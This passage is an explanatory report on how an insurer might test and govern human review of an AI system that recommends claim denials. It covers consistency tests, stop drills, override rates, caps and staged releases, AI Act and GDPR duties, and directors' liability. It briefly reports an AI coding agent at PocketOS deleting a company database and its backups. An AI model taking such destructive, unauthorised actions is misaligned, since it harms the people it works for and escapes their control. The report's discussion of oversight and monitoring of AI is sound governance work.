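A seeded-error test uses one output per claim, but many AI systems can answer the same question differently the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and 18 AI models answered each question six times.

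The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The average for those five models fell to 85.8%.

Occasional mistakes lower a model's score more on the stricter measure than on a single try. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but four answers drawn at random from those six are all correct only a third of the time. Models with similar single-try scores can therefore differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

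Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the rest came from questions it got wrong every time. Repeating a claim would expose only the first kind of failure, because a system that always makes the same mistake looks consistent. The insurer should therefore also make harmless changes to some claims, such as reordering the pages, and check whether the recommendation changes.

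The percentages do not apply to insurance claims, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the gap between results from one try and from many is a good reason to run perhaps 200 claims ten times each before approval. Ahuja's production standard also required the same output every time for the same input.

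### Working without the tool and stopping it

In another test, reviewers decide claims without the AI system, or without the tool that flags probable errors, so that the insurer learns whether they could cope if either failed. The claims should contain the same types of seeded error as the main test. If reviewers catch 75% of missing pages unaided but 50% with the system's recommendation on the screen, the recommendation is probably making them less careful.

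The second test is a stop drill, which measures how long it takes to halt the system. For example, the test coordinator might place ten denials with the same misread billing code in the queue at five o'clock on a Friday. Timing starts when the first one appears and ends when nothing more can leave the insurer. The coordinator records when someone spots the pattern, when that person decides to stop the system and when it stops.

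The drill may reveal that the reviewer thinks she needs a manager's permission, or that the only person with the password is on holiday. It may also reveal that the stop button doesn't stop everything. The insurer's letter software holds denials for 48 hours, so halting only the AI system would leave up to two days of letters waiting to go out.

The insurer can use the result to estimate how many more claims an AI agent would complete before it was stopped. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a month around the clock completes about 14 an hour. If the insurer needed 2.5 hours to stop it, as OpenAI did in the incident it disclosed, the agent would complete about 35 more claims.

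### Two sets of indicators

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for effective human review, with an indicator for each. The paper is about software security, but the conditions apply equally well to claims. The EDPS checklist, written for EU institutions, covers many of the same points.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Related measure from EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors caught without the AI system | Regular tests of decisions made without the system |
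| Time | Median review time against the time available, and length of the queue | Maximum workload per shift, and average reaction time |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | Evidence that each decision can be traced to its grounds |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions recorded first, and how often they differ from the AI's | No direct equivalent |
| Vigilance | Seeded errors caught over time, and override rate against the system's error rate | Error detection rate, override frequency, and accuracy and speed on injected anomalies |
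| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Independent outside audit |
| Authority to halt | Time to halt in drills, with a log of the drills | A formal right to stop the system without reprisal |

EDPS also recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, with different kinds of outcome in the sample. The insurer would therefore check approvals as well as denials.

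Neither list comes with evidence that organisations following it have fewer accidents. Ghanem's article reports no experiment, and the EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool rather than a formal test of compliance. Some of the indicators can also mislead. A median review time, like an average, can hide reviews that miss the deadline, and a documented right to stop the system may never have been used. Measures from seeded errors and drills are the most useful because they record what reviewers did.

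### Why an override rate needs an error rate

Override frequency appears in both lists, and a board will probably see it more often than any other figure because software can count it automatically. Suppose the insurer's reviewers override 40 of the 4,000 recommendations they see, or 1%. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, they may be catching nearly every error. But the insurer's system is wrong 5% of the time, so 40 overrides can correct at most about a fifth of the 210 wrong denials.

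Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing. That is fair if the reviewer has seen enough cases. A full-time reviewer at the insurer handles about 1,600 claims a month, including about 84 wrong denials, so a month without an override would be strong evidence that she is not reviewing. A colleague who covers for her one afternoon and reviews 20 claims has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no wrong denials.

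EDPS warns that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, so a high intervention rate is not reassuring.

An override rate can match the error rate even when reviewers are overriding many of the wrong recommendations. In the earlier example, reviewers overrode about 113 wrong denials and about 114 correct recommendations. These 227 overrides were 5.7% of the recommendations they saw, close to the true error rate of 5.3%, but half of them were mistakes. To find out whether reviewers are changing the right recommendations, the insurer has to check a sample of both overridden and accepted ones against the full records.

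### What the tests can miss

A seeded-error test covers only the errors that somebody thought to seed, and practice on those may not help reviewers catch others. In another of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two targets, but the extra screens contained only one of them. The students got better at finding only that one. If the insurer keeps seeding missing pages, its detection rate may rise every quarter while reviewers miss misapplied exclusions as often as before.

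Ghanem proposes a comparison that can expose part of this problem:

*ratio = share of the system's own errors missed ÷ share of independently seeded errors missed*

Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the real errors from the parallel run but only 20% of the errors that staff invented, a ratio of 2. Ghanem treats any ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the system, but it could also mean that the invented errors were too easy to catch. Either way, the insurer should use the 40% in its calculations. The comparison can't reveal errors that neither the staff nor the system has produced yet, such as those caused by next year's drugs.

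People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection. A parallel run could have the opposite effect, because reviewers know that no patient depends on their answer. The insurer can reduce both problems by continuing to seed a few errors after launch, when reviewers' decisions affect patients and testing is routine.

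The results also go out of date quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published in November, and 16 of the 18 models they tested were released in between. One of the models they had used to select questions was no longer available, and its provider was redirecting requests for it to a newer version. A deployer whose requests were redirected this way could believe it was still using the model it had tested.

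A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. When Kelly and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its single-try score fell from 95.6% to 90.9%, and its score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A vendor might make such a change to save money and consider it minor.

The EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes. Ghanem would repeat the measurements after every change of model or vendor, using secret test cases that change regularly. The insurer can do this only if its contract requires the vendor to announce changes in advance. It could then test the review with 50 new seeded errors before each new version goes live, which would take about five hours of reviewers' time.

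## What limits the harm when a reviewer misses an error

About 192 wrong denials a month get past the insurer's reviewers, and some would get past any review. When a new fault appears, the number of patients it reaches depends largely on how long it runs:

*patients affected = wrong denials a day × (days to discover the fault + days to stop it)*

An insurer can reduce the harm from a faulty software update, even if its reviewers catch no more errors, by trying the update on a small share of claims first or by finding the fault sooner. Suppose an update causes 20 extra wrong denials a day that reviewers don't catch. The first appeal reveals the fault after 21 days and the insurer needs two more days to stop the letters, so 460 patients receive a wrong denial. If the insurer had first tried the update on 5% of claims, 23 patients would have received one. If it had used the update on all claims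 but discovered the fault after 3 days, 100 would have.

### Limits that work before anyone notices

A staged release tries a change on a few cases first. It helps only if the stage lasts long enough for errors to show and somebody examines the results before the next stage. Over 21 days, a stage covering 5% of the insurer's claims would include about 350 claims, and the faulty update would wrongly deny about 28 of them instead of the usual seven. Staff would see the difference if they checked all 350 against hospital records. A one-week trial judged by the number of appeals would miss it, because no appeals would have arrived yet.

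Australia's Robodebt scheme had trial stages, but the government learned little from them. The scheme took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over a period, often a whole year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging over the year would show A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have had undeclared income while on benefits. If she didn't correct the figure, the system could raise a debt against her.

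A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, investigated the Robodebt scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), says only about 40% of people contacted the department during the 2015 pilots. Most of the others could therefore expect an automatic debt. In September 2016 the department expanded from a limited release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without having properly evaluated the pilots.

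A cap limits how much a system can do before a person has to look. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a cap but had not connected it to its trading software. On 1 August 2012, a fault made the software send millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. These findings are from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

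The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

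Knight also lacked a check that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The insurer could have its letter software make a similar comparison and hold all letters if it receives more denials than the claims system has recorded.

Caps work best against sudden, large faults. If the insurer normally sends 2,000 denial letters a month, or about 67 a day, a cap of 100 a day would let 20 extra letters through. But if all 20 concerned one drug that normally produces two denials a day, a cap of five a day for each drug would hold every letter about that drug after the fifth. Management should therefore set caps for each kind of claim as well as for the total.

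Delays before irreversible steps give people time to object. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder said a single command had also wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the company hosting the data later recovered it and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before deleting data for good.

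A delay is useless if nobody is likely to act during it. Robodebt gave people a chance to correct the averaged figure, but some had moved house and never saw the letter, and others could not get payslips from five years earlier. The department treated their silence as a reason to go ahead.

### Finding errors that got through

Outcome monitoring means following what happens after the system's decisions. The insurer could track how often hospitals cancel treatment after a denial, and compare denial rates between drugs, hospitals and groups of patients. Staff can then investigate any sudden change, which might come from an error in the system or from a new policy.

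Somebody has to be responsible for reading the signals. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's failure, its computers sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the trading software, the first about 90 minutes before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring the average time to detect and recover from errors, and the share of seriously wrong outputs that staff correct before anyone acts on them. Either measure would expose unread warnings.

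A fault can also get through a sampled audit, even a large one. Massachusetts uses AI to score essays in its school tests, and a person also scores 10% of them. In 2025 the system mis-scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays because of what the state called a temporary technical issue, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). If the state chose the 10% at random, people should have rescored about 140 of the mis-scored essays. These would have been scattered among 75,000 checks, where people and software probably often differ by a point anyway.

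A teacher in Lowell found the problem in mid-July by comparing pupils' essays with their scores. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a local official rescored it as six. The state gives schools preliminary results each year so that they can report mistakes. It had resolved this one by early August, and families typically don't receive full reports until the autumn.

The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% may not be enough. A larger sample would help less than it seems if the existing one already contained about 140 errors and nobody acted on them. The state might do better to investigate every large gap between the human and AI scores, such as zero against six, since even one could reveal a fault.

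### What appeals can and cannot show

Complaints and appeals come from people who know things the organisation may not, such as whether a patient has already tried a cheaper drug. They are therefore a good way to discover faults, but a poor way to count them. Suppose 192 of the insurer's 2,000 monthly denial letters are wrong, and that 10% of the wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with 1% of the others. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, the result is:

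| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 192 | 1,808 | 2,000 |
| Patients who appeal | 19 | 18 | 37 |
| Patients who do not appeal | 173 | 1,790 | 1,963 |

The insurer reverses 19 denials on appeal, only a tenth of its wrong denials. It reverses 51% of the denials that patients appeal, although only 9.6% of all its denials are wrong, because patients with a good case are more likely to appeal. So neither the number of reversals nor the reversal rate measures how many denials are wrong.

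Changes in the number of reversals over time can mislead too. If a clearer letter doubles the number of appeals from both groups, reversals rise to 38 even though the system is no worse. To estimate the real error rate, the insurer has to check a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 200 would contain about 18 wrong ones, which would suggest that between 5% and 14% of unappealed denials are wrong. Checking the sample would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes per denial.

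Very few people successfully challenged Robodebt debts, given the size of the scheme. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging, about one for every 900 people refunded. To appeal, people had to understand what had happened to them, but the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

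Even so, the first few rulings contained enough information to stop the scheme. Tribunal members found that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and that reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The department complied with each ruling for the person who had appealed but continued averaging for everyone else. According to the Canberra Times, the rulings would have become public if the department had appealed them to the tribunal's second tier. A single reversal can justify stopping a system when the reason for it applies to other cases.

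Somebody senior therefore has to read the reasons. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on the themes of tribunal decisions and the share overturned. These reports would include settled and withdrawn cases, because an organisation can otherwise keep its weakest cases out of the reversal rate by settling them.

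Appeals also take time. The same guidance gives a median of 16 weeks for tribunal cases against Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. If the insurer waited that long for a ruling, it would send about 700 more wrong denials.

### Stopping the system

Stop authority is a named person's recognised power to halt the system without asking permission. At Knight, senior staff saw the unusual positions when the market opened, but the firm had no procedure setting out when to disconnect. Technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading, losing the firm an average of about $10 million a minute.

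Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight trading servers and missed the last, where the new settings activated a defective function that the firm had not used since 2003. During the emergency, technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Returning to an earlier version is a common plan for a faulty AI update, but it is safe only if somebody has tested the earlier version with the current settings.

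The insurer should write down triggers for stopping denial letters that apply even when the cause of the errors is unknown. For example, the clinician on duty might stop all denial letters after three wrong denials of the same kind in one day, or after any denial that delayed urgent treatment. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend basing the decision to withdraw a system on concrete failure thresholds. A separate person, such as the chief medical officer, should decide when to restart, because the manager with the backlog will want to restart early.

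A stop also has to reach everyone who might act on the output. In October 2025, an AI system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that safety staff cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal still reported it to a police officer assigned to the school. The student described police arriving with guns pointed, according to WMAR-2 News' *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert*. Fifteen people had received the original alert. If the system had sent it only to the reviewers until they confirmed it, this would not have happened, though the response to a real gun would be delayed by a minute or two.

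Robodebt, by contrast, continued because the people with the power to stop it did not want to. According to the commission's overview, it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. In August 2018 outside lawyers sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019, after two court cases and advice from its most senior legal adviser.

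A board could guard against this by having some warnings bypass the managers who promised the savings. If an appeal, an audit or a lawyer suggests that the same fault affects many people, the insurer's head of claims should have to tell the board within a fixed time, and either stop the system or give written reasons for continuing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar rule for draft legal advice, with three months to finalise it or record why not.

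### Keeping the service running

Stopping the system can harm people too, because a patient who needs approval tomorrow cannot wait for a repair. Without the system, staff would need about 20 minutes to decide each claim. A month's 10,000 claims would take about 3,300 hours, the equivalent of 21 full-time jobs, but the insurer's review hours cover only two and a half.

With 400 hours, the reviewers could decide the 1,000 most urgent claims and about 200 others. The board should decide in advance what happens to the remaining 8,800. Holding them all would be safe for only a few days, so the insurer might approve cheap treatments automatically, hold claims that can wait, and arrange for former claims staff or another firm to handle some of the rest.

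Extra staff help only if they can do the work. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary employees to handle enquiries, and even its experienced compliance officers struggled with the system. The insurer's substitutes would need training, logins and access to hospital records before the emergency, and its own reviewers would need regular practice to maintain their skills.

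### Repairing the harm

To repair the harm, the insurer first has to find everyone affected, including those who never complained. It can search for every denial with the same fault only if it has kept, for each claim, the documents the system received, the software version, the recommendation and the final decision. In Massachusetts, the testing contractor rescored the affected essays, and staff also re-examined randomly chosen batches in case the fault had affected more essays than they thought.

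The insurer should then write to the patients, reverse the denials and pay for treatment, without waiting for each patient to appeal. It may also have to notify regulators. While it investigates, it should stop anything that adds to the harm. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia should not pursue disputed debts unless the law expressly allows it.

Refunding money late does not undo all the harm. Australia refunded A$746 million to Robodebt's victims and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion, but some people had already gone hungry or died by suicide. In June 2026, more than six years after the government stopped averaging, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages about A$3,800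 each. Compensation also could not undo the harm to a patient whose illness has become untreatable, so the insurer can't use a generous compensation scheme to justify weak limits on urgent denials.

Finding the cause of an error matters as much as correcting the affected cases. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally used test data to quote prices. The firm fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after every failure, to find faults in the arrangement rather than someone to blame.

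If the insurer finds a page missing, it should check every tool that reads the same scans, including any it uses for dental or travel claims. The vendor should also tell its other customers. Organisations can fail to do this even after a scandal. In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would use its own reading of the law to review debts affected by another way of allocating income, although a tribunal had cast doubt on that reading two months earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman added a postscript about the decision to its guidance on learning from tribunals.

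### When safeguards fail together

Different kinds of safeguard can miss the same errors, just as two reviewers can. Suppose a reviewer, an AI monitor and a monthly audit each miss 30% of the insurer's 300 wrong denials. If they missed errors independently, about eight would get past all three. But if 60 of the denials result from a missing page, and all three safeguards rely on the same incomplete file, at least 60 will get through.

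PocketOS had backups, but one command could delete both the backups and the original. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, which is when staff most needed it. Knight's compliance reviews missed much the same problems as its controls, because the first review mostly listed those controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the trading software itself malfunctioned.

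Outside reviewers can also share an organisation's errors if they rely on it for information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, examined Robodebt in 2017. The departments gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, and when he pressed them for earlier advice against it, they gave a false account to explain that advice away. His report, written with considerable input from the department running the scheme, concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report for years as independent proof that Robodebt was lawful, although it repeated the departments' own error.

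The insurer can look for shared causes by listing what each safeguard depends on and asking which would still work if that failed:

| Safeguard | What it depends on | If a page never arrived | If the claims software is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The claims file | Misses the error unless she phones the hospital | Cannot see the claim |
| AI monitor | The claims file | Misses the error | Stops |
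| Audit of claims files | The claims file | Misses the error | Has to wait |
| Cap on denial letters | A count in the letter software | Works only if denials rise sharply | Works |
| Audit against hospital records | The hospital's own files | Finds the error if the claim is in the sample | Works if the auditor has a separate list of claims |
| Appeal | The patient and her doctor | Finds the error if she appeals | Works if she can reach staff by phone or post |

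The insurer would probably gain more from an auditor who requests 50 files a month directly from hospitals than from a second AI monitor, because the first three safeguards all read the claims file.

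## What the law requires of human review and of directors

The law already requires some of the safeguards described so far and will require others. As of December 2026, the EU's main rules on human review of AI are law but do not yet apply. Data protection law does apply, and under it a decision can count as automated even if a person approved it. Directors also have their own duties under company law and, in some industries, under a regulator's rules.

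### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The insurer's claims system may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, including healthcare. On a plain reading, neither category includes a private insurer's tool for deciding claims. A wrong denial can still do more damage than a wrong premium. If the insurer runs part of a public health scheme, the Act probably does cover the tool. Management should settle this with a lawyer before telling the board which duties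 apply.

Article 14 applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building in the necessary tools or by telling the deployer what to put in place. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
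- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after seeing wrong suggestions. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But both reviewers may look at the same picture, so the second check could add little.

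Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. If the claims system were high-risk, the vendor would have to give the reviewer a way to override a denial, and the insurer would have to choose a reviewer who understands the policy and has the authority to override. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a reviewer given three minutes for a review that takes six would have to argue that she lacks the necessary "support".

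Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- who is likely to be affected;
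- what harm they might suffer;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the regulator. Many private companies, including most that use AI to screen job applicants, do not have to carry out this assessment.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week beforehand. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to prove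 compliance without knowing what evidence was required.

Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that was the final deadline for systems already on the market before the high-risk rules began, so a public body should check the legal text before assuming that a new purchase has until 2030 to comply.

A system that lawfully reached the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. An insurer that bought a listed system in early 2027 could use it for years without the vendor having to meet Article 14, and the vendor would have a reason to describe every update as minor.

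The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but law firms describe the change differently. Lewis Silkin (2026) says that providers and deployers must still take steps to support their staff's knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level. Cooley says the duty has moved towards the European Commission and national governments, which must help companies build that knowledge. The difference matters little for reviewers of high-risk systems because, as Lewis Silkin points out, the competence and training requirements in Article 26 remain.

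Once the duties apply, a company that breaches Article 14 or 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### When a decision with a reviewer still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

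Companies can avoid the prohibition by having a person take part in the decision, but EU regulators' guidelines limit what counts as taking part. As Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the system's output. If a person routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

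At the insurer, 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations skip review, and any denials among them go out with no human involvement, so the insurer would need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22. The contract exception would not be enough by itself, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Few board papers that promise "human review of uncertain cases" will mention that the automated decisions in the remaining cases may be unlawful.

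For the other 4,000, the answer depends on how the reviewers work. Reviewers probably take part in the decision if they open the hospital's request, compare it with the policy and can cancel the letter, but probably don't if they see only the system's summary or need a manager's consent to disagree.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had.

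Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating only the bank's final step as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and could not explain it to the customer.

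The SCHUFA judgment makes purely formal human review much less useful as a legal defence. It also means the company supplying a score can be responsible for the decision, so the insurer's vendor may need its own legal basis for the recommendations. The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it.

The insurer's system is right about 95% of the time, so even careful reviewers would accept most of its outputs. A high acceptance rate therefore should not decide whether reviewers are exercising independent judgement. A test with deliberately inserted errors would give a court better evidence.

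The UK has had different rules since February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. They may automate most of the significant decisions they make about people, provided they tell those people and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so a British health insurer would gain less from the change than a lender.

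Levitina criticises the GDPR for requiring human involvement without setting any standards for the people involved. They may be underqualified, biased, too trusting of the system or too reluctant to use it. A company that considers its review meaningful may also decide it does not have to tell people about the automation. A patient who receives a denial signed by a reviewer then has no reason to suspect that the reviewer never opened her file.

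### When shareholders can sue directors

The rules above apply to organisations, but directors can be personally liable to their own company if they fail to oversee it. The best-developed law on this comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court considered a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board. But it set a very high bar for liability, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Your Board Needs a Plan for AI Oversight* quotes as "only a sustained or systemic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

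Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a version of this test in 2006. Shareholders must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring serious warnings. In both cases, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness or a terrible outcome is not enough.

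Procedure makes these cases harder still, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue without the board's agreement, shareholders must usually allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially. They must do this before they can demand evidence through the lawsuit, so they depend on documents that the company must hand over on request. In March 2025, Delaware largely limited those documents to formal records such as minutes and board papers. The papers the insurer's board received about its AI system, and the minutes of its discussion, could therefore decide a case before any director gives evidence.

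*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what shareholders must allege to sue directors for failing to monitor a risk. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, and managers had received warnings about contamination. But the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, and the shareholders' allegations supported the conclusion that the board had made no effort to monitor it.

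A company can have a safety system for its AI without having a board-level system. An insurer, for example, could have trained reviewers, a written procedure and a detailed log of overrides, while its directors had no regular way to learn that wrong denials were reaching patients.

Shareholders made a similar argument about Boeing after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that after the first crash the directors treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the shareholders proceed with claims that the directors had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither the Boeing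 ruling nor *Marchand* established that any director was liable, because both courts assumed that the shareholders' factual allegations were true.

A claim over AI would probably look more like the case against directors of the software company SolarWinds. Hackers used the company's software to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the roughly two years before the attack became public. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022 because the company had committees responsible for the risk, and poor reporting between them and the board did not amount to bad faith. The judge also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. Under this standard, a board that sees "a human reviews all outputs" on a slide once a year might well escape liability, even if the review hardly works.

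No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable yet for failing to oversee an AI system. The 2025 AI rulings most relevant to human review came in lawsuits that customers and job applicants brought against companies, not directors. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let contract claims against UnitedHealth proceed but dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an AI tool to cut short patients' care, although its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 collectively pursue an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies software for screening applications.

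Rulings like these could still matter to directors. Once a judge has allowed a case to proceed on the claim that a company's human review was a pretence, a board that never discusses the ruling has arguably ignored a warning.

State governments can sue too. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state still has to prove this, and the defendant is the company, not its directors.

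### What a bank supervisor expects of a board

Financial supervisors expect more of directors than Delaware's courts do, and they can act without proving bad faith. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but they cover all the models such a bank uses, including AI models.

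The PRA expects the board to approve a framework for managing the risk that a model is wrong or that somebody misuses it, and to set limits on how much of that risk the bank will take. The board should receive regular reports against those limits and challenge the results of the most important models. To do this, directors need to understand what a model can and cannot do, the conditions under which it performs acceptably, what happens if it performs badly, and what would limit the damage. The bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

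The principles also treat human corrections as a source of risk. When staff override or adjust a model's output, the bank should document the reasons, and people independent of those staff should review significant adjustments. The insurer could usefully adopt this practice for claims, since its reviewers may add about as many errors as they remove.

Of the rules covered here, these PRA principles come closest to what a board needs before approving an AI system, because they require the board to set a limit in advance and then receive figures it can compare with that limit. Those figures mostly describe the model, and the PRA does not ask how many wrong outputs get past a reviewer. The principles are supervisory expectations rather than legislation, and they do not apply to a British health insurer.

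### What the White House Accord asks of boards

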